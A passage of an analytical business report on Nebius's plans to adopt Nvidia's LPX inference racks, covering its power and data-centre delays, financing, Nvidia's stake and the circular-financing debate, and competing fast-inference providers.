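Nebius has contracted far more power than its working data centres can use. In August it raised its target for contracted power at the end of 2026 from more than 4 gigawatts to 5, and ServerNews reports that it had secured 4 by November. Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)* points out that the target for contracted power had risen with every quarterly report for a year. The target for connected power, which counts only data centres that have electricity, stayed at 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt.

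Connected power doesn't earn money immediately either. Nebius still has to commission the building, install the network and clusters, deploy its software and bring in customers, which takes a few months, according to Korolenko, quoted in Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*. Korolenko expected the capacity connected in 2026 to come into active use during the first half of 2027.

In November, Nebius delayed some of its colocation capacity (space in data centres that other companies build and run) until the first half of 2027. The delayed capacity includes later phases of a site in Vineland, New Jersey, where Microsoft has contracted capacity. Nebius says the customer contracts remain in force, so it expects to earn the revenue later.

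The delay matters because, as of February, Nebius planned to deliver more than half of the remaining Microsoft tranches in the second half of 2026 and to earn a full year's revenue from the contract in 2027, according to MarketBeat. If the last tranches arrive in the spring, Nebius will earn only part of a year's revenue from them in 2027.

By August, a public hearing on the Vineland site had ended without a vote, and the developer, DataOne, needed approval for a new layout because the project had switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells. Korolenko said that month that the switch shouldn't significantly affect the schedule. Nebius had delivered every tranche due by then, but the later phases fell behind schedule within three months. It isn't clear from the reports of the results whether the hearing, the fuel cells or something else caused the delay.

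Fuel cells let Nebius avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they are another long commitment. 24/7 Wall St. reports an agreement with Bloom for about 250 megawatts of guaranteed capacity on ten-year terms, with fees of up to $2.6 billion. An LPX rack would earn nothing while its building was delayed, so construction and power schedules affect the service as directly as chip supply does.

### Financing and the share price

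Nebius had $7.4 billion in cash at the end of September and $14 billion in long-term debt. According to 金融界, it expects to cover 75 to 85 percent of its 2027 capital spending with prepayments and loans backed by contracts. ServerNews includes the company's own cash in the same percentage. The remaining 15 to 25 percent comes to between $6 billion and $11 billion. If Nebius has already counted its cash, it will need to find all of that from other sources.

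Nebius can sell more shares, as it did in the second quarter, when it raised about $2.8 billion at an average price of $224 a share. At a lower price, it would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller stake in the company. It could also borrow more, but it already pays more in interest than it earns in operating profit.

Investors reacted badly to the November report despite the strong quarter. Revenue beat analysts' expectations by 8 percent, but analysts had hoped for about $3.37 billion for the full year, well above the low end of Nebius's range. 金融界 reported that the shares fell about 10 percent before the market opened on 12 November, and the headline of *Nebius-Quartalszahlen* (2026) gave the day's loss as 14 percent. Other AI shares had been falling for a week, so some of the decline may have had little to do with Nebius. 金融界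 linked the rest to the revenue forecast and worries about paying for the expansion, and did not mention LPX.

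## Why Nebius came first and how long the lead may last

Nvidia supplies Nebius's chips, helps it design data centres and has rights to about 9 percent of its shares. These ties probably helped Nebius become the first AI cloud to adopt LPX, but they are unlikely to keep it ahead for long. Neither company said the deal was exclusive, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had agreed to take Groq chips five months earlier.

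### Nvidia's stake in Nebius

Nvidia first invested in December 2024, when it joined a $700 million funding round two months after Nebius returned to Nasdaq. The Next Web (2026) put that stake at about 0.5 percent of the company, worth around $33 million at the time.

On 11 March 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger investment in Nebius, putting in $2 billion as part of a partnership to develop and build AI data centres. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026), Nebius said the deal would help it deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. That is at least five times the power it expects to have connected at the end of 2026. Nebius's shares rose about 15 percent that morning.

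In return, Nvidia got a warrant, a right to obtain shares that it could not exercise until 11 September. The quarterly list of American-listed shares that Nvidia has to file leaves out warrants like this one, so Nebius looks like a small holding there, worth $329 million at the end of June. TechSpot reported in August that Nvidia controlled 9.3 percent of Nebius, including the warrant, and that the March investment was then worth around $4.68 billion.

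Nebius says the two companies also work together on data-centre design, hardware health monitoring and more efficient inference, including in Token Factory. LPX fits easily into that work, and Nvidia presented it only five days after announcing the investment. But neither company has said that the $2 billion investment required Nebius to adopt LPX or gave it the racks on special terms, so any link between the investment and the adoption is only a guess.

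### Earlier firsts

Nebius had been early with Nvidia hardware before. Probably around the end of 2025, it announced Europe's first working production installation of the GB300 NVL72, the rack generation before Vera Rubin. That installation was in Finland, where Nebius also received its first Vera Rubin rack in July.

Nebius also holds Exemplar Cloud status, which Nvidia gives to clouds that come close to the performance of its own reference design. Nebius earned it for training on two generations of GPU, the H200 and the GB300. On the GB300, it had to meet a 95 percent threshold in every benchmark. Nebius claims only to be "among the first" to earn the status. It calls the status independently verified, but Nvidia sets the standard and owns part of Nebius.

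The Exemplar tests cover training, so they are weak evidence of how well Nebius will run LPX. They are better evidence that Nebius can get new Nvidia racks working properly, an ability Nvidia would want in a launch customer.

### What each company gains

The companies have said little about their motives, so most of what follows is inference.

Nvidia gets a public customer for technology that cost it $17 billion. Without Nebius, the only adopter in its August release would have been Groq, whose endorsement would have persuaded few people because it invented the technology. Nvidia can also learn from Nebius how LPX performs under commercial traffic and what developers will pay for it.

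Nvidia needs that evidence because it hopes to sell many of these racks. According to Cailian Press (财联社), Jensen Huang has said that in a data centre used for coding, he would give about a quarter of the space to Groq chips and the rest to Vera Rubin. Few clouds will follow that advice until another cloud has shown that the racks can pay for themselves.

LPX gives Nebius something to sell besides the GPUs that other neoclouds also rent. In its August release, Nvidia described LPX as a way for cloud companies to offer "differentiated compute", and Nebius can offer that as long as few others have the racks.

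Nebius may also hope that helping Nvidia with LPX will get it other hardware sooner, which could be worth more than LPX itself. At $25 million per megawatt a year, getting 100 megawatts of GPUs into service one month earlier would bring in about $208 million, slightly more than a year's gain from the successful 20-megawatt LPX service in the earlier example. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has promised Nebius priority.

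Nebius probably came first partly because its Token Factory already sells access to small open models by the token, and LPX is easiest to use with those models. Groq sells such access too and has far more experience with LPUs, but it became an official Nvidia cloud partner only in August and still has to install Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia's stake in Nebius can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia has also put about $2.35 billion into CoreWeave, which had a working Vera Rubin rack before Nebius did.

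### The circular-financing objection

Critics argue that Nvidia makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is by funding the companies that buy them. Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion in a cloud company, which spends it all on Nvidia racks. Nvidia records $2 billion in revenue, gets its cash back less the cost of making the racks, and owns shares in the customer. This is an ordinary investment if the cloud company rents out the racks at a profit, but if it can't find enough customers, Nvidia has in effect swapped racks for shares in a struggling company, and its sales figures overstated demand.

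Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, told Fortune that "Nvidia is buying demand here." In the same article, Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer at Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, was more concerned about the customers' debts, saying that the companies Nvidia funds are getting weaker and that its support enables them to borrow. In November, the *Financial Times* columnist Rana Foroohar considered what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed (*This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, 2026). Vendor financing means that a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them so that they can buy its products.

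At roughly $40 million per megawatt, Nebius would need $200 billion to build 5 gigawatts of capacity, and Nvidia's $2 billion investment covers 1 percent of that. But if lenders and prepaying customers cover 80 percent of a $10 billion project, $2 billion is enough to fund the rest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Nvidia's investments in neoclouds as money for the part of a project that lenders typically won't finance.

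Nvidia supports neoclouds much more through guarantees than through direct investment. Parekh cites a tally by the technology news site The Information, which found that by its July quarter Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, compared with just over $7 billion invested directly in AI clouds. Nvidia has agreed to pay some landlords if their tenants default. According to Network World's *Nvidia's next move?*, Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue by committing to buy computing capacity from them if necessary. The commitments are about twice the $80.5 billion in cash and short-term investments that Nvidia held in April, although they would not all fall due at once. Neither Nvidia nor Nebius has said that any of these commitments cover LPX.

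Nvidia rejects the criticism. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, described its stakes as investments in once-in-a-generation companies, with limited downside. Huang told CNBC that this is the first generation of startups to need tens of billions of dollars before making a profit, and that somebody has to provide the money. The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* reports that the companies involved reject the word "circular", and compares the practice with the financing that makers of telecoms equipment and aircraft have long given their customers.

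Nvidia is also setting up financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other investors to raise more than $500 billion over time for AI companies that need computing power. Nvidia stresses that this capital is not its own revenue. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley said the arrangement eases the worry about circular financing because outside investors would provide most of the capital, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

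In the same report, the technology writer Ben Thompson called Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut", since Nvidia uses its profits to make its customers' financing cheaper. This seems the most useful way to look at it. Price cuts are common and there is nothing improper about them. But if Thompson is right, some of Nvidia's customers would buy less at full price, which is a large part of the critics' argument.

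### Whether Nvidia is buying demand for LPX

Both adopters that Nvidia named in August have financial ties to it. Nvidia has a stake in Nebius and planned to join Groq's funding round that month. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants LPX independently of Nvidia's support.

AWS's deal with Nvidia is better evidence, because Amazon doesn't need Nvidia's money. In March, Nvidia's Ian Buck told Reuters that a deal to supply AWS with a million GPUs also included Groq chips, which AWS plans to use for inference together with six other Nvidia chips. But the companies did not disclose the financial terms, and the Groq chips were part of a large package, so Amazon may have wanted them badly or may have agreed to try a small number.

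The objection is also weaker for Nebius's GPUs than for its LPX racks. Meta, Microsoft and others have signed large contracts for Nebius's computing power, and many customers pay in advance. Nvidia therefore isn't the only source of demand for the GPUs, but no customer has publicly committed to using LPX at Nebius.

The terms on which Nebius got the racks would be the most direct evidence. If it paid a normal price out of its own cash or customers' prepayments, Nebius presumably expects developers to want fast tokens. If Nvidia lent it the racks, guaranteed their revenue or agreed to buy their unused capacity, the critics would have a good case. Nebius might disclose some of this in its annual report, though it may not list a small order separately.

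Developers' behaviour will be easier to observe. Named customers who pay a premium for LPX month after month, and who don't depend on Nvidia's money, would suggest real demand. A second, larger order from Nebius would be stronger evidence, since a company that took a few racks mainly to please a shareholder would have little reason to buy more. Steep discounts, or Nvidia being the main user of the service, would be evidence against real demand. The size of the order is undisclosed and the service hasn't visibly opened, so both explanations remain possible.

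### Other companies with plans for LPX

Groq announced on the same day as Nebius that it plans to install LPX and Vera Rubin with help from the computer maker Dell. It gave no launch date either.

Groq could easily end up with more LPX racks than Nebius. Converge Digest's *Targets 200 MW Capacity by 2027* describes an expansion that would give Groq about a fifth to a quarter of the power Nebius expects to have connected at the end of 2026, but Groq runs its cloud for inference, while Nebius rents most of its capacity out. Groq's customers already use trillions of tokens a week. Nebius has experience at roughly that scale too, since the Token Factory customer that reached 200 billion tokens a day was using 1.4 trillion a week.

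The AWS deal means Nebius was not the first cloud company to agree to take Groq chips. Its claim to be the first AI cloud to do so may well be accurate, since Nvidia tends to use that term for specialists such as Nebius and CoreWeave. But AWS has far more customers than Nebius, so the head start would matter much less once AWS offered a comparable service.

CoreWeave has not announced plans for LPX, but it already has the GPUs that LPX needs. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Vera Rubin NVL72 was available in CoreWeave's cloud. CoreWeave could probably add LPX faster than a company without those GPUs.

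As of early December, Nebius still appears to be the only cloud or model developer to have announced that it will adopt LPX, and no company, including Nebius, appears to have opened a service that uses it.

### Cerebras and other fast inference

Developers don't have to wait for LPX to get fast tokens. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips and came second in the Gemma test, already sells access to open models. It also supplies the computing for OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode, which has a promised speed of 750 tokens per second, according to Cailian.

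OpenAI's mode may be the harder one for Nebius to compete with. At 750 tokens per second, the coding agent in the earlier example would finish in about 203 seconds, compared with 169 on LPX and 373 on an ordinary endpoint. Ultrafast would therefore save most of the time that LPX saves, assuming the agent wrote the same number of tokens and the other delays stayed the same. It would also run an OpenAI model, whereas Token Factory can offer only open-weight models. Many developers would probably wait 34 seconds longer for a better model.

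Cerebras, which recently went public, may also reach customers through other companies' data centres. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, said earlier this year that it would combine its racks with Cerebras chips. If AMD's GPUs handle prefill and the Cerebras chips handle decode, clouds could buy a rough equivalent of Vera Rubin with LPX from Nvidia's competitors.

| Seller | Hardware for fast decode | Position in early December 2026 | Customers |
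|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | LPX | Planned | Developers using open models on Token Factory |
| Groq | Its existing LPUs | In service, with LPX planned | More than six million developers, and large companies |
| AWS | Groq chips from Nvidia | Planned | AWS customers |
| Cerebras | Its own chips | In service | Developers using open models |
| OpenAI | Cerebras chips | In service | Users of its Ultrafast mode |
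| SambaNova | Its own chips | In service | Developers using open models |

Groq has published the most about its scale, but comparing megawatts would not show which company can serve the most users, because these chips produce very different numbers of tokens from the same power.

### How long being first can last

The Vera Rubin NVL72 offers a precedent. CoreWeave was the first AI cloud to get one running, but its lead lasted only months, and by early December Nebius and several larger companies had theirs running too.

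Nebius's lead with LPX will probably be about as short. If it opens the service early in 2027, it might be the only cloud selling LPX for three to six months, and a lead of more than a year would be surprising. Groq could also open first, given its experience with LPUs. Nvidia has good reason to want other clouds to follow quickly, because it earns more by selling racks to many of them than by protecting one cloud's lead.

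Difficulty raising money could slow some of them down. In one week in October, shares in Nebius, CoreWeave and another neocloud, IREN, fell by 15 to 20 percent, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent, according to Parekh. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raised the question of how many neoclouds the market and Nvidia can support. A neocloud that has to pay 15 percent to borrow may well put off buying racks with no guaranteed customers. But Nebius would face the same pressure, while AWS can draw on Amazon's money and Groq has just raised $1 billion in two rounds.

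Nebius also can't count on keeping the customers it wins early. It promises that developers will be able to start using LPX by changing a model's name, but many inference clouds, including Groq's, accept requests in much the same format. A developer could leave almost as easily by also changing the address and account key. Customers with their own models on dedicated endpoints would be harder to win away, because a rival would have to load and test those models first. If Nebius wants more than a few months of publicity from being first, it should try to get such customers onto LPX before Groq does.
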